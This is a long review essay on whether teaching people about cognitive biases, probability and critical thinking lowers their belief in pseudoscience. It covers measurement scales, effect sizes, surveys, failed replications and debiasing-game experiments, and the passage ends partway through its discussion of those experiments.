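# Does training in cognitive biases make people less susceptible to pseudoscience? The evidence from debiasing studies and its limits

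## What is taught, what is measured, and why the two might be connected

Debiasing training is teaching or practice meant to reduce one or more cognitive biases, the systematic errors in human judgment that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s. Many teachers and psychologists hope that learning about biases, probability or critical thinking also makes people less likely to believe unsupported claims about health, the supernatural or self-improvement. Researchers have looked for this effect in surveys, laboratory experiments, university courses and large school trials.

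A woman with a cold starts a homeopathic remedy on the second day, feels well a week later and credits the remedy. Most colds clear up in about a week whatever the patient does, so her recovery is what one would expect if the pills did nothing. She cannot learn this from her own experience, because she never sees how that cold would have gone without the pills. If she takes them for every cold, she will see many recoveries but have no untreated cold to compare them with.

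Psychologists call her mistake a causal illusion, which means judging that one thing causes another when the data show no relation between them. In the laboratory they produce it with invented patient records in which a drug makes no difference to recovery. Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018), in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, point out that people tend to use ineffective treatments for complaints that often go away by themselves, such as back pain. Frequent recovery and frequent use both strengthen the illusion. The apparent success then encourages people to use the treatment more and recommend it to friends.

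A course in reasoning might improve someone's answers on a reasoning test, change their opinion of a pseudoscientific remedy, or stop them from buying it. These are separate outcomes, and few studies measure both of the first two. Even fewer track what people buy.

### The basic terms

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in judgment that departs from a stated standard of good reasoning. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, use a normative model as their standard, meaning a formal account of how people should judge or choose, such as probability theory. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, use the word more loosely, for any tendency in judgment, harmful or not. In their sense, a driver who always keeps to the right has a bias, but it is a mistake only in a country like England, where people drive on the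 left. In the stricter sense, the woman with the cold is biased because she judges the remedy without comparing recoveries with and without it.

An unwarranted belief is one that a person holds without adequate evidence or against the evidence. *Epistemically unwarranted beliefs scale, development and evidence of validity* (Ferrer-Urbina, Elgueta and colleagues, 2025) sorts such beliefs into paranormal ones (premonitions, for example), pseudoscientific ones (homeopathy) and conspiracy beliefs (a secret plot behind the attack on the twin towers). People who hold beliefs of one kind are more likely to hold the others, so researchers often combine them into a single score. But an unwarranted belief is not itself a bias. Someone can pick up a false idea about vaccines from a relative she has good reason to trust, without showing any cognitive bias, and training against biases then has little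 to correct.

Pseudoscience consists of claims that people present as scientific but that lack the evidence or methods science requires. Philosophers have long disputed where it begins, a question they call the demarcation problem. Schmaltz and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Hauntings, homeopathy, and the Hopkinsville Goblins*, treat the difference between science and pseudoscience as one of degree and offer fallible warning signs rather than a definition. These include heavy reliance on anecdotes, misused technical vocabulary, claims that no test could refute, and persistence after refutation. A claim can show some warning signs and not others. The homeopathic idea that dilution strengthens a remedy contradicts established science, yet researchers have tested homeopathic remedies hundreds of times. A lack of evidence is not enough to make a claim pseudoscientific, since every new hypothesis starts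 without any. Anyone writing a questionnaire about pseudoscience therefore has to decide which claims to include, and some of those decisions will be open to argument.

### What the lessons teach

The most direct approach is to teach biases by name. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online lesson that does this. Participants answer three trick questions, see the right answers with an explanation of the bias behind each question, and then write down what they have learned. One of the three biases is the base rate fallacy, the neglect of how common something is. Another is the availability bias, the tendency to judge things frequent because examples, such as a neighbour's enthusiastic story about a cold remedy, come easily to mind.

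Courses in probability teach the standard itself. Bayes's rule, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, has an especially simple form in terms of odds, and Soll and colleagues put it that way:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the woman thinks the remedy has a one in five chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 95 percent of colds are gone within ten days if the remedy works and 90 percent if it does not. Her recovery within ten days then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.264, so her confidence should rise from 20 percent to about 21 percent. These numbers are invented, but one recovery is very weak evidence for a cure whenever the complaint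 nearly always clears up on its own.

Critical thinking is a much looser label. Dwyer (2025), in *Critical Thinking in Everyday Life*, defines it as deliberate, self-monitoring judgment that draws on a disposition to think and on skills of analysis, evaluation and inference, and that makes a logical conclusion more likely. A course may cover fallacies, the reliability of experts and the difference between correlation and cause, and sometimes biases and probability. Some courses also use refutational teaching, which explains why particular false claims are wrong. It needs separate treatment because a student who is told that homeopathy does not work can drop that belief without reasoning any better about the next remedy.

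Training can also differ in whether it describes an error or supplies a procedure against it. *Debiasing*, a handbook chapter by Larrick (2004), calls the first training in biases and the second training in rules, and Barberia and colleagues built a lesson on both. Their students first received a personality report that seemed individual but had the same content for everyone. Then they tried a number puzzle, in which they knew that the series 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and could test other series to find it. People typically suspect "numbers rising by two" and try something like 8-10-12. This fits both their guess and the real rule, which is any rising series, so it can't show them that the guess is wrong. These exercises were training in biases. The instructor then taught students a rule, to consider the opposite, which means looking for reasons why one's first idea might be wrong. In the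 puzzle, this means trying a series that should fail if the first idea is right. Training in biases would warn the woman with the cold that people see cures where there are none, whereas training in rules would teach her to ask how long colds last in people who take nothing.

That lesson starts with a trick because people see biases in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. A student who has just admired a fake personality report will find it harder to assume that the lesson is about somebody else. Awareness alone may still not help much. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) concludes from earlier work that people also need specific strategies and have to recognise the situations that call for them.

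All of these lessons try to change the person. Soll and colleagues compare them with changes to the circumstances in which people decide, such as the American rule that gives customers three days to cancel most purchases over $25 from door-to-door sellers. Such a rule may save someone the price of a useless supplement, but it doesn't teach them anything about supplements or reasoning.

### From the lesson to the pharmacy

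For a lesson in reasoning to keep anyone from relying on a useless remedy, four things have to happen:

1. Training reduces a bias on a test.
2. The person recognises the bias outside class.
3. An existing unwarranted belief weakens, or a new one does not form.
4. Behaviour changes: the person leaves the remedy on the shelf, say, or sees a doctor sooner.

Any step in this chain can fail. Soll and colleagues point out that to debias themselves, people must know the right principle, recognize the situations in which it applies and be motivated to apply it. A student may correctly explain in an exam why correlation does not establish cause, but miss the same problem when she judges her own recoveries. Even if she sees that her recoveries prove little, she may still believe in the pills because her mother swore by them. And if she stops believing in them, she may buy them anyway because she thinks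 they are cheap and harmless.

If each of the four links between training and behaviour held for half of the people who had passed the one before, training would change the behaviour of one person in sixteen. The figure of one half is arbitrary, but the example shows how training could clearly improve results on a test of bias and still have a barely visible effect on what people buy.

A study may test only one link. An experiment with a bias test straight after the lesson covers the first link. A questionnaire about beliefs before and after a university course covers the third, often without any check on whether the students' reasoning improved. A fall in belief does not prove that it did, because refutational teaching could produce the same fall directly. Surveys that compare reasoning scores with beliefs involve no training, so they can show that the two are correlated but not that a lesson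 would change either.

Psychologists call applying what one has learned to new material transfer. Transfer is near if the new material resembles the lesson and far if it differs in subject, setting or time. Bishop and colleagues introduce the rule about correlation with a person who eats a candy bar one day, has acne the next and blames the chocolate. A similar question about coffee and headaches on the same worksheet would call for near transfer. The woman needs far transfer when she stands in a pharmacy half a year later with a friend's recommendation in mind. The second link in the chain depends on far transfer, which ordinary tests seldom come close to measuring. Bishop and colleagues retested their students with new questions after an unusually long 16 months, but they acknowledge that the questions had the same format as before and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught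 the course. Dwyer complains more broadly that thinking in everyday life often bears little resemblance to the thinking that schools test.

### How researchers measure belief

Tobacyk's *A Revised Paranormal Belief Scale* (2004) contains the most widely used questionnaire in the field. People rate 26 statements, such as "Astrology is a way to accurately predict the future," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 26 to 182. Its seven subscales cover traditional religious belief, psychic powers, witchcraft, superstition, spiritualism, extraordinary life forms and precognition, the supposed ability to foresee the future. Tobacyk counts a phenomenon as paranormal if it would violate a basic principle of science if it were real. He concedes that one of his items, life on other planets, does not meet this definition.

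Wording matters a good deal in such a scale. An earlier version included the item "Dreams can provide information about the future", and Tobacyk noticed that a person might agree with it for ordinary reasons, such as having once remembered in a dream where she had left a lost object. He replaced all three of the old precognition items, and the subscale's test-retest reliability (the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, here four weeks apart) rose from .60 to .81. This helps anyone measuring the effect of a course, because answers that drift on their own within a month can hide that effect or be mistaken for it.

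The scale has four items on religious belief, covering God, the soul, the devil, and heaven and hell, but none on medicine. Tobacyk's sample of 217 students in the southern United States had an average total of 89.1. They averaged 6.3 out of 7 on the religious items, which therefore contributed about 25 points to that total. A course could greatly improve students' judgment of health claims without changing their totals, and a devout student who rejects astrology and homeopathy can still get a middling score.

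Teachers who want a closer fit write their own inventories. Dyer and Hall (2018), in *Effect of Critical Thinking Education on Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs in College Students*, listed 37 unwarranted claims, each with a short description, and had students rate them from 1 ("totally sure it's false") to 5 ("totally sure it's true"). The vaccine item reads "Routine childhood vaccines cause developmental problems such as autism in children." The chiropractic item is the claim that manipulating the back "can effectively cure most physical maladies". A student who thinks chiropractic helps only with back pain should reject that claim, so a lower score on it would not show that she had stopped believing in chiropractic altogether.

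Dyer and Hall drew up the list to match the topics of the course they were evaluating. It covers health claims and conspiracy theories that Tobacyk's scale omits, but a lower score may therefore reflect what the lecturer said about those claims. They could partly check this because the three instructors had covered different topics. Because students may also write what they think the teacher wants to read, a researcher collected the answers and the instructors never saw them. Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues object that Dyer and Hall published no evidence that the inventory is reliable, or that it is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. They cut their own questionnaire, for Chilean adults, from a larger pool of items to twelve, including "Most humans only use about 10% of their brain", and then to nine. It is short and has better statistical properties, but nine items are too few to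 show which remedies a person believes in.

### Effect sizes, and doubt about everything

Different questionnaires have different scales, so researchers usually report effects as Cohen's *d*, a difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean:

*d* = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The two means may also come from one group before and after a course. If scores follow a bell curve and training lowers belief by a *d* of 0.5, the average trained person scores lower than about 69 percent of untrained people. At a *d* of 1, the figure is 84 percent. Bishop and colleagues put the usual effect of successful debiasing at about 0.5 on tests of the biases themselves. An effect of that size on a reasoning test is no reason to expect the same on a belief scale.

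Published values of *d* are also not always comparable, because they can be calculated in different ways. In Dyer and Hall's critical thinking classes, the average belief score fell from 2.6 to 2.0, and the standard deviation at the start was 0.63. Dividing the drop by the standard deviation gives a *d* of 0.95, which is a large change, but Dyer and Hall report 2.62. Their figure matches the result of a common conversion formula, 2√(*F*/*df*), using their test statistic *F* of 233.9 and about 136 degrees of freedom (*df*, roughly the number of students). That formula is suited to comparing two separate groups. When it is applied to the same students before and after a class, it gives a larger number the more similar their individual changes are, even if the average change is the same. The 2.62 is therefore not comparable to the usual 0.5.

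A lower belief score is ambiguous in a second way, which no formula can resolve. Students may have become better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones (discernment), or they may doubt everything more. Schmaltz and Lilienfeld similarly distinguish scepticism, which stays open to evidence, from cynicism, which does not. The following invented ratings, on a scale from 1 (surely false) to 5 (surely true), compare two courses whose students started out alike.

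| Claim | Before | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeopathic pills cure colds (false) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Magnetic bracelets relieve arthritis (false) | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Vaccination prevents measles (true) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Regular exercise lowers blood pressure (true) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Average for true claims minus average for false claims | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

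In both courses the average rating for the false claims drops from 3.3 to 2.3, so a questionnaire with only false claims would make the courses look equally good. But the students in course A now doubt vaccination about as much as they used to doubt the claims that critics of homeopathy most often attack. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims has not widened, so only course B has taught discernment.

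 Course A's students even end up rating vaccination, at 3.3, slightly below where they had first put homeopathic pills.

To detect this, a researcher has to include claims that deserve belief. Dyer and Hall's inventory contained 12 statements of scientific fact, such as that NASA was exploring Mars with remotely controlled vehicles, but they used these as distractors and to catch students who answered in a fixed pattern. Tobacyk's scale has no such set.

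Bishop and colleagues designed their reasoning test to check whether training also made students more critical of sound arguments. Most questions presented a weak argument, such as one that credits a new law with a fall in crime merely because the fall came afterwards. Students rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). Two further questions presented arguments that gave fair support to their conclusions. Over the semester, the trained students' average rating fell from 6.10 to 5.88 on one of these and from 4.21 to 3.97 on the other, while the untrained students' averages changed little. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Bishop and colleagues still allow that the training may have made some students a little more critical of sound arguments, but they cannot tell whether that was excessive doubt or a proper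 loss of overconfidence.

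## Surveys: do better reasoners and trained professionals believe less?

If sound reasoning protects people from pseudoscience, people who reason well should believe less of it, even without training. Psychologists check this by giving the same people a reasoning test and a belief questionnaire. Better reasoners usually believe less, but the difference is modest, and it is unclear whether their reasoning is the cause.

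### How closely reasoning and belief go together

Researchers usually measure reasoning with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Psychologists treat the score as a measure of analytic thinking, the readiness to check the first answer that comes to mind, although people who are quick at arithmetic also do well.

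*Analytic cognitive style predicts religious and paranormal belief* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2012) added a second kind of puzzle. In one example, Jake is picked at random from a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. He lives in a posh suburb and puts a lot of time into his career, and the solver has to say whether he is more likely a nurse or a doctor. The description suggests a doctor, but the odds of that start at 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. By Bayes's rule, the description would have to fit doctors 199 times as often as nurses to make the two equally likely. Pennycook and colleagues gave both kinds of puzzle to 267 English speakers from several countries, recruited through an earlier survey on sleep paralysis. The participants also filled in Tobacyk's paranormal belief scale without its religious items.

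*Epistemic Rationality* (Ståhl and van Prooijen, 2017) used a longer set of reflection puzzles with two online samples of a little over 300 Americans each. Participants were also asked about paranormal beliefs and conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. The second sample also took short numeracy and vocabulary tests as a measure of general ability.

Both teams report Pearson's correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative here because higher test scores go with lower belief. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in belief accounted for by a straight-line prediction from test scores.

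| Survey | Reasoning measure | Belief | *r* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, second study | Reflection puzzles | Paranormal | −0.31 | 10% |
| | Nurse-or-doctor puzzles | Paranormal | −0.23 | 5% |
| Ståhl and van Prooijen, first study | Reflection puzzles | Paranormal | −0.29 | 8% |
| | Reflection puzzles | Conspiracy | −0.29 | 8% |
| Ståhl and van Prooijen, second study | Reflection puzzles | Paranormal | −0.22 | 5% |
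| | Reflection puzzles | Conspiracy | −0.21 | 4% |
| | Numeracy and vocabulary | Paranormal | −0.23 | 5% |
| | Numeracy and vocabulary | Conspiracy | −0.33 | 11% |

Correlations of this size allow many exceptions. If scores follow bell curves and *r* is −0.3, about 40 percent of people who score in the top half on the reasoning test are still in the more believing half on the questionnaire. With no correlation, the figure would be 50 percent.

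Part of the overlap may also come from something else, such as schooling. Pennycook and colleagues therefore calculated how much the cognitive tests improved a prediction based on sex, age, politics, education and religious practice. The tests explained a further 6 percent of the variation in paranormal belief and 2 percent in conventional religious belief.

Fewer surveys measure belief in pseudoscience, such as faith in useless remedies, separately from belief in ghosts or conspiracies. In *A validation of the Pseudoscience Endorsement Scale*, Torres, Barberia and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2023) asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity, how far they agreed with 20 popular pseudoscientific claims, such as that mobile phones raise the risk of brain tumours. Torres and colleagues then dropped eight claims that fitted poorly with the rest, including one with which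 a well-informed person might agree, that vitamins and minerals can improve health and prevent disease.

Torres and colleagues report a different coefficient, Kendall's tau. For any two people, it is the chance that the one with the higher test score also has the higher belief score, minus the chance of the reverse. For the reflection puzzles, tau was −0.18, so, leaving ties aside, the better reasoner in a pair was the weaker believer about 59 percent of the time. Squaring tau does not give a share of variation, but for bell-shaped scores one can first convert it with the formula *r* = sin(π × tau ÷ 2), which gives −0.28 and a share of about 8 percent. The scores in this study did not follow bell curves, so this figure is only rough, but it is close to those in the table.

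Two other measures correlated more strongly with pseudoscientific belief. Participants who scored higher on a true-or-false quiz on scientific facts believed less pseudoscience (tau −0.27). The strongest cognitive correlate was how profound participants found randomly generated sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Those who rated them more profound also believed more pseudoscience (tau 0.33).

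When Torres and colleagues put these measures into one regression with age, sex, schooling and socioeconomic status, together they accounted for 33 percent of the variation in pseudoscientific belief. The nonsense ratings had by far the largest weight, and the reflection puzzles were no longer a statistically significant predictor. Reflection may still matter, though. If reflective people believe less because they see through empty statements, holding the nonsense ratings constant will hide that effect.

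The nonsense test also helps distinguish discernment from doubting everything. Torres and colleagues mixed real motivational sayings in with the nonsense, and believers in pseudoscience rated the real sayings as more profound too (tau 0.25). Discernment, measured as the gap between a person's ratings of real sayings and of nonsense, correlated only weakly with belief (tau −0.10). Believers differed from sceptics mostly in how readily they found any sentence profound. Every item on the belief scale is a claim that the researchers reject, so some of the high scores may come from people who tend to agree with what they read.

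The tendency to see design in random events is closely related to causal illusions. Ståhl and van Prooijen showed their first sample ten series of ten coin tosses and asked how random or determined each one looked. People who rated the tosses as more determined scored higher on all three of the study's belief measures, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.32, or 4 to 10 percent of the variation in belief. The woman who credits her recovery to a homeopathic remedy makes a similar mistake, but judging coin tosses is still a different task from judging a medicine.

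The wider literature is less consistent than these surveys. Dean, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function*, reviewed 71 studies and found the results too varied to combine in a meta-analysis. The findings that recurred most were that believers in the paranormal rely more on intuition, look more for confirmation, and do worse at if-then reasoning and at recognising randomness. The average paper reported 43 significance tests. About two of these would be expected to be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if none of the effects existed, but only 12 of the 71 papers corrected for this. Only two papers had registered their plans in advance. Most samples were undergraduates, who tend to do better on cognitive tests and believe less in the paranormal than the general public.

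Bensley (2023), in *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs*, also found mixed results when people rated their own thinking. Those who said they trusted their intuition held more unsubstantiated beliefs quite consistently, but those who said they enjoyed analysis did not consistently hold fewer. In his own research with colleagues, people who said they waited for good scientific evidence before accepting a claim held fewer such beliefs, while people who distrusted the motives of scientists and of others in general held more. A course that only makes students cynical may therefore not help them, though a correlation cannot prove this.

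Few surveys go beyond belief to measure what happens in people's lives. Bensley reports one in which scores on a critical thinking test correlated at −0.33 with a measure of 134 bad outcomes. His examples of these outcomes, unprotected sex and a regretted post on social media, have little to do with pseudoscience.

These correlations also indicate roughly how much a course could reduce belief. Suppose, generously, that a correlation of −0.3 is entirely causal, and that a course raises reasoning scores by a *d* of 0.5, the usual effect of successful debiasing. Belief would fall by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 standard deviations. The average trained person would have weaker beliefs than about 56 percent of untrained people, compared with 50 percent if the course had no effect. A course that lowers belief by much more than this probably does more than improve reasoning, such as telling students which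 claims are false.

### Ability, motivation and information

A reasoning test measures how well people can reason when asked to. Outside the test, they may not make the effort, or they may use their skill to defend what they already believe. Ståhl and van Prooijen therefore also gave people a questionnaire on how much they cared about having well-founded beliefs, including whether it mattered to them to doubt claims that lack evidence.

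In their first study, better reasoning was associated with less paranormal belief mainly among people who scored high on this questionnaire. Among those one standard deviation above average, each additional standard deviation on the reflection puzzles was associated with paranormal belief 0.72 points lower on a seven-point scale. Among those one standard deviation below average, the difference was 0.16 points and not significant. The second study found the same pattern for paranormal belief but did not confirm the first study's similar result for belief in conspiracy theories.

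Ståhl and van Prooijen used a separate questionnaire to measure how strongly people regard rationality as a moral duty for everyone. In the second study, reflection was associated with lower paranormal belief among people who scored low on this questionnaire but not among those who scored high, which the researchers had not expected. Their idea that scepticism takes both ability and motivation is plausible, but two surveys with partly conflicting results are a weak basis for a course. If the idea is right, lessons in reasoning will do little for students who don't care whether their beliefs are well founded.

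The two teams also disagree about which ability matters. Pennycook and colleagues found that scores on the puzzles with tempting wrong answers predicted belief even after allowing for general ability, which itself added nothing. Ståhl and van Prooijen found the reverse in their second study. This matters for teaching because a course might instil a habit of checking one's first answer, while general ability is much harder to raise. The tests may partly explain the disagreement. Ståhl and van Prooijen measured ability partly by numeracy, which overlaps with the arithmetic in the reflection puzzles, so allowing for ability left less for the puzzle scores to predict. Bensley notes that few studies of unsubstantiated beliefs measure both critical thinking and general ability.

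Even people who are willing and able to reason well need relevant facts. García-Arch, Ballestero-Arnau and colleagues (2022), in *Disproven but still believed*, asked 268 people in Spain to rate 13 pseudoscientific claims about psychology, alternative medicine and supposed causes of harm. Participants also said how often they had heard each claim and whether they had ever heard that it was false. They rated their own tendency to think analytically rather than taking a test.

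For the psychology claims, more analytic people believed less only if they had met disproving information. Among people who had heard that a claim was false, the standardised slope was about −0.20. Among those who had never heard this, it was −0.01, so analytic people believed the claim as much as anyone else. Someone who has only ever heard that handwriting reveals character may have no reason to analyse the idea. García-Arch and colleagues suggest that teachers combine critical thinking with explicit refutation to reduce belief in very familiar claims.

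The other two topics did not follow this pattern. Analytic people believed claims about alternative medicine (−0.12) and causes of harm (−0.16) somewhat less, whether or not they had heard a rebuttal. García-Arch and colleagues also tested interactions between disproving information and every other predictor and let an automatic procedure discard the weak ones, which makes chance findings more likely. The study relied on participants to remember whether they had heard a rebuttal, and a person who already doubts a claim may be more likely to read criticism of it and to remember doing so.

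For all three topics, the more often people had heard a claim, the more they believed it. This does not necessarily mean that repetition persuades, since people interested in homeopathy will hear more about it. Still, a teacher who describes a long list of false claims in order to criticise them has a reason to check what students remember afterwards.

### Does prompting people to think lower belief?

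None of these surveys can show whether better reasoning causes disbelief. People who grow up in a sceptical household may learn both to check their answers and to distrust astrologers, without either habit causing the other. To find out, researchers have to change how people reason and see whether their beliefs change too.

In *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) first ran a survey, which found the usual correlation between analytic thinking and religious disbelief. They then ran four experiments using subtle prompts meant to trigger analytic thinking. In one, participants looked at a picture of either Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* or a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God. Gervais and Norenzayan reported that the prompts increased disbelief and took this as evidence that analytic thinking causes it.

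The result has replicated poorly. In *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the experiments in a preregistered study with 941 participants at several sites. Belief was slightly higher after the analytic prompt (*d* = 0.07), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 in the predicted direction to 0.25 in the opposite direction. If the prompt lowers belief at all, the effect is probably smaller than 0.12. Studies using other prompts have had mixed results. Disbelief rose in a small Turkish sample, while religiosity rose in two American samples.

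Even the correlation with religious belief may depend on the order of the questions. *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and one with mixed results. In the last, the correlation was not significant when participants answered the religion questions before the reasoning test. Perhaps people describe their faith differently when they have just struggled with trick questions. Pennycook and colleagues always gave the reasoning tests first. Torres and colleagues gave the pseudoscience scale first and still found a correlation, so this order effect cannot explain their result.

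The failed replications are weaker evidence against training than they may seem. Looking at a picture of a statue may not make anyone think harder, in which case the experiment did not test the effect of harder thinking. A semester of instruction also differs greatly from a glance at a picture. And religious belief is a poor stand-in for belief in pseudoscience, since few people learn their religion from claims about evidence. But the prompts were the most direct test of causation in this literature, and without them only a correlation remains, which several causes could produce.

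### Education and professional training

Long education provides much more training than any prompt, yet it is only weakly related to pseudoscientific belief. In the survey by Torres and colleagues, the correlation between years of schooling and belief was only −0.08 (tau), and it disappeared once they controlled for scientific knowledge and the other measures. García-Arch and colleagues, however, found that people with a university education believed less pseudoscience about psychology and alternative medicine, by roughly a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. They found no difference by education in beliefs about supposed causes of harm.

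Some earlier surveys even found that educated people used alternative medicine more. Torres and colleagues suspect that their results differ because their scale covers much besides remedies. Income may also play a part, since alternative treatments cost money. McCaffree and Saide, in *Why is Critical Thinking so Hard to Teach?*, conclude from American surveys that education affects which unsupported claims people believe more than it affects how many they believe. For example, college graduates were more likely to believe in psychic healing, while people with only a high school education were more likely to believe in astrology. A questionnaire with many questions about astrology would therefore make education look more protective than one with many about psychic healing.

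Torres and colleagues found in their survey that knowledge of science, measured by a quiz, was more closely related to disbelief than years of schooling were. The quiz was short and not very reliable, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But people who find science convincing probably also learn more of it, so the causation could run either way. Dean and colleagues cite surveys in which students of natural science, medicine and psychology believed less in the paranormal than students of education, theology or the arts. That difference could come from what the students learned or from which students chose each field.

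Pharmacists have scientific training, and customers ask them about remedies. In *Deciphering the Roots of Pharmacists' Critical Thinking About Pseudoscientific Claims*, Watanabe, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024) asked 571 pharmacists across Japan to rate 16 pseudoscientific claims, such as that a cabbage placed on the head reduces fever, and four true statements. Total scores could range from 20 to 100, with higher scores indicating more scepticism. The average was 72.9. Choosing the middle answer every time would have given a score of 60, so the typical respondent was sceptical, but not firmly.

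Graduates of the six-year pharmacy course scored significantly higher than graduates of the older four-year course. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the modernised teaching may be responsible. However, Japan introduced the longer course only in 2006, so its graduates are mostly younger, and the comparison did not account for age. Scores tended to fall with age, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. The six-year graduates may be more sceptical because they studied for two more years, trained more recently or belong to a different generation.

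Watanabe and colleagues also did not survey anyone outside the profession, so they cannot say whether pharmacists are more sceptical than their customers. The four true statements correlated only weakly with the total score and were left out of the final scale. One reason could be that nearly all pharmacists know facts such as the body's need for cholesterol. Another could be that accepting true claims and rejecting false ones are partly separate skills.

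Training in other professions doesn't make people immune to pseudoscience either. García-Arch and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 20 percent of British physicians used some form of complementary or alternative medicine, most of them without training in it. A doctor may use a treatment without believing in it, for example by offering acupuncture because patients ask for it. Torres and colleagues cite research that found pseudoscientific beliefs widespread among teachers, including myths about the brain. We can't tell from these findings whether doctors and teachers would believe more without their professional training.

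Examples of famous people are even weaker evidence. Bensley recounts how Arthur Conan Doyle, a trained physician and the creator of Sherlock Holmes, believed in fairies because of children's photographs. Sceptics speak of a "Nobel disease" when a laureate takes up a dubious cause, as the chemist Linus Pauling did with large doses of vitamin C. These cases show that very able people can hold odd beliefs, as we would expect from a correlation of −0.3. People remember such laureates because their beliefs are surprising. To learn whether laureates are more or less credulous than comparable scientists, we would need to know what proportion of each group holds such beliefs.

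A single survey of people who study biases by choice can't show whether studying them reduces belief in pseudoscience. Such people include readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and participants in workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that McCaffree and Saide mention among groups promoting critical thinking. Even if hardly any of them believed in homeopathy, their studies might not be the reason, because people who already distrust homeopathy are more likely to join such a group, and those who find the group's ideas unconvincing tend to leave before anyone surveys them. Questioning the same participants before a workshop and a year later would show whether they had changed, but not whether they would have changed anyway. To find that out, the organisers would have to admit some applicants at random and follow the rejected ones as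 well.

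## Experiments that train people against named biases

The first attempts to train people out of their biases had discouraging results. In a 1982 review, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff distinguished four increasingly thorough methods: warning people about a bias, telling them in which direction it pushes their judgment, giving them feedback on their own answers, and combining feedback with extended coaching. Warnings did little to reduce bias. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, cite his review as one of several works showing that knowing about biases is not enough to reduce them.

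Later researchers therefore added practice and feedback. Their experiments mostly measure whether training reduces bias on a test, which is the first link between training and behaviour. The results depend a good deal on how soon after the lesson people take the test and how closely it resembles the lesson.

### Games and videos

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in Pittsburgh, funded by a research agency of the American intelligence services. They randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that invite biased answers. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased their decisions were and then does practice problems. The video explains the same biases with acted scenes and advice,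 but gives no feedback.

The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character and neglecting their situation). The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or fact one meets), representativeness (judging how probable something is by how typical it looks, as in the nurse-or-doctor puzzle) and social projection (assuming that other people think and feel as one does). Participants answered bias questions before the training, right after it, and online 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. About a fifth dropped out before the last test.

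| Experiment | Training | *d* right after | *d* at follow-up | Fall in bias score right after | Fall at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (8 weeks) | Game | 1.68 | 1.11 | 46% | 35% |
| | Video | 0.69 | 0.66 | 19% | 20% |
| Second (12 weeks) | Game | 1.74 | 1.16 | 32% | 24% |
| | Video | 1.75 | 1.07 | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour's work, but the values of *d* compare people with their own earlier scores. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so they could not tell how much people would have improved by taking the test again. Korteling and colleagues describe a later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues that did include an untrained group. People in that group watched a video unrelated to biases, and they gave less biased answers eight weeks later than right after the video. Practice with the questions evidently helps somewhat, though less than the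 games did.

The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game did better overall, clearly in the first experiment and more narrowly in the second, where its advantage at 12 weeks fell just short of statistical significance. Morewedge and colleagues attribute this advantage to the game's personal feedback and practice. The game also lasted twice as long as the video, which could explain part of the difference.

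Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, the video group's average score rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game group's rose only from 36 to 59, yet the game group committed fewer biases. People can evidently get better at identifying a bias without improving as much at avoiding it, as Fischhoff's conclusion about warnings would suggest.

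The first experiment also tested transfer. Its questions covered six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game taught. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on the untaught forms (*d* = 0.65) as on the taught ones (*d* = 0.24), so they had not simply memorised solutions. This was still near transfer, because the untaught questions came from the same researchers and appeared in the same kind of test.

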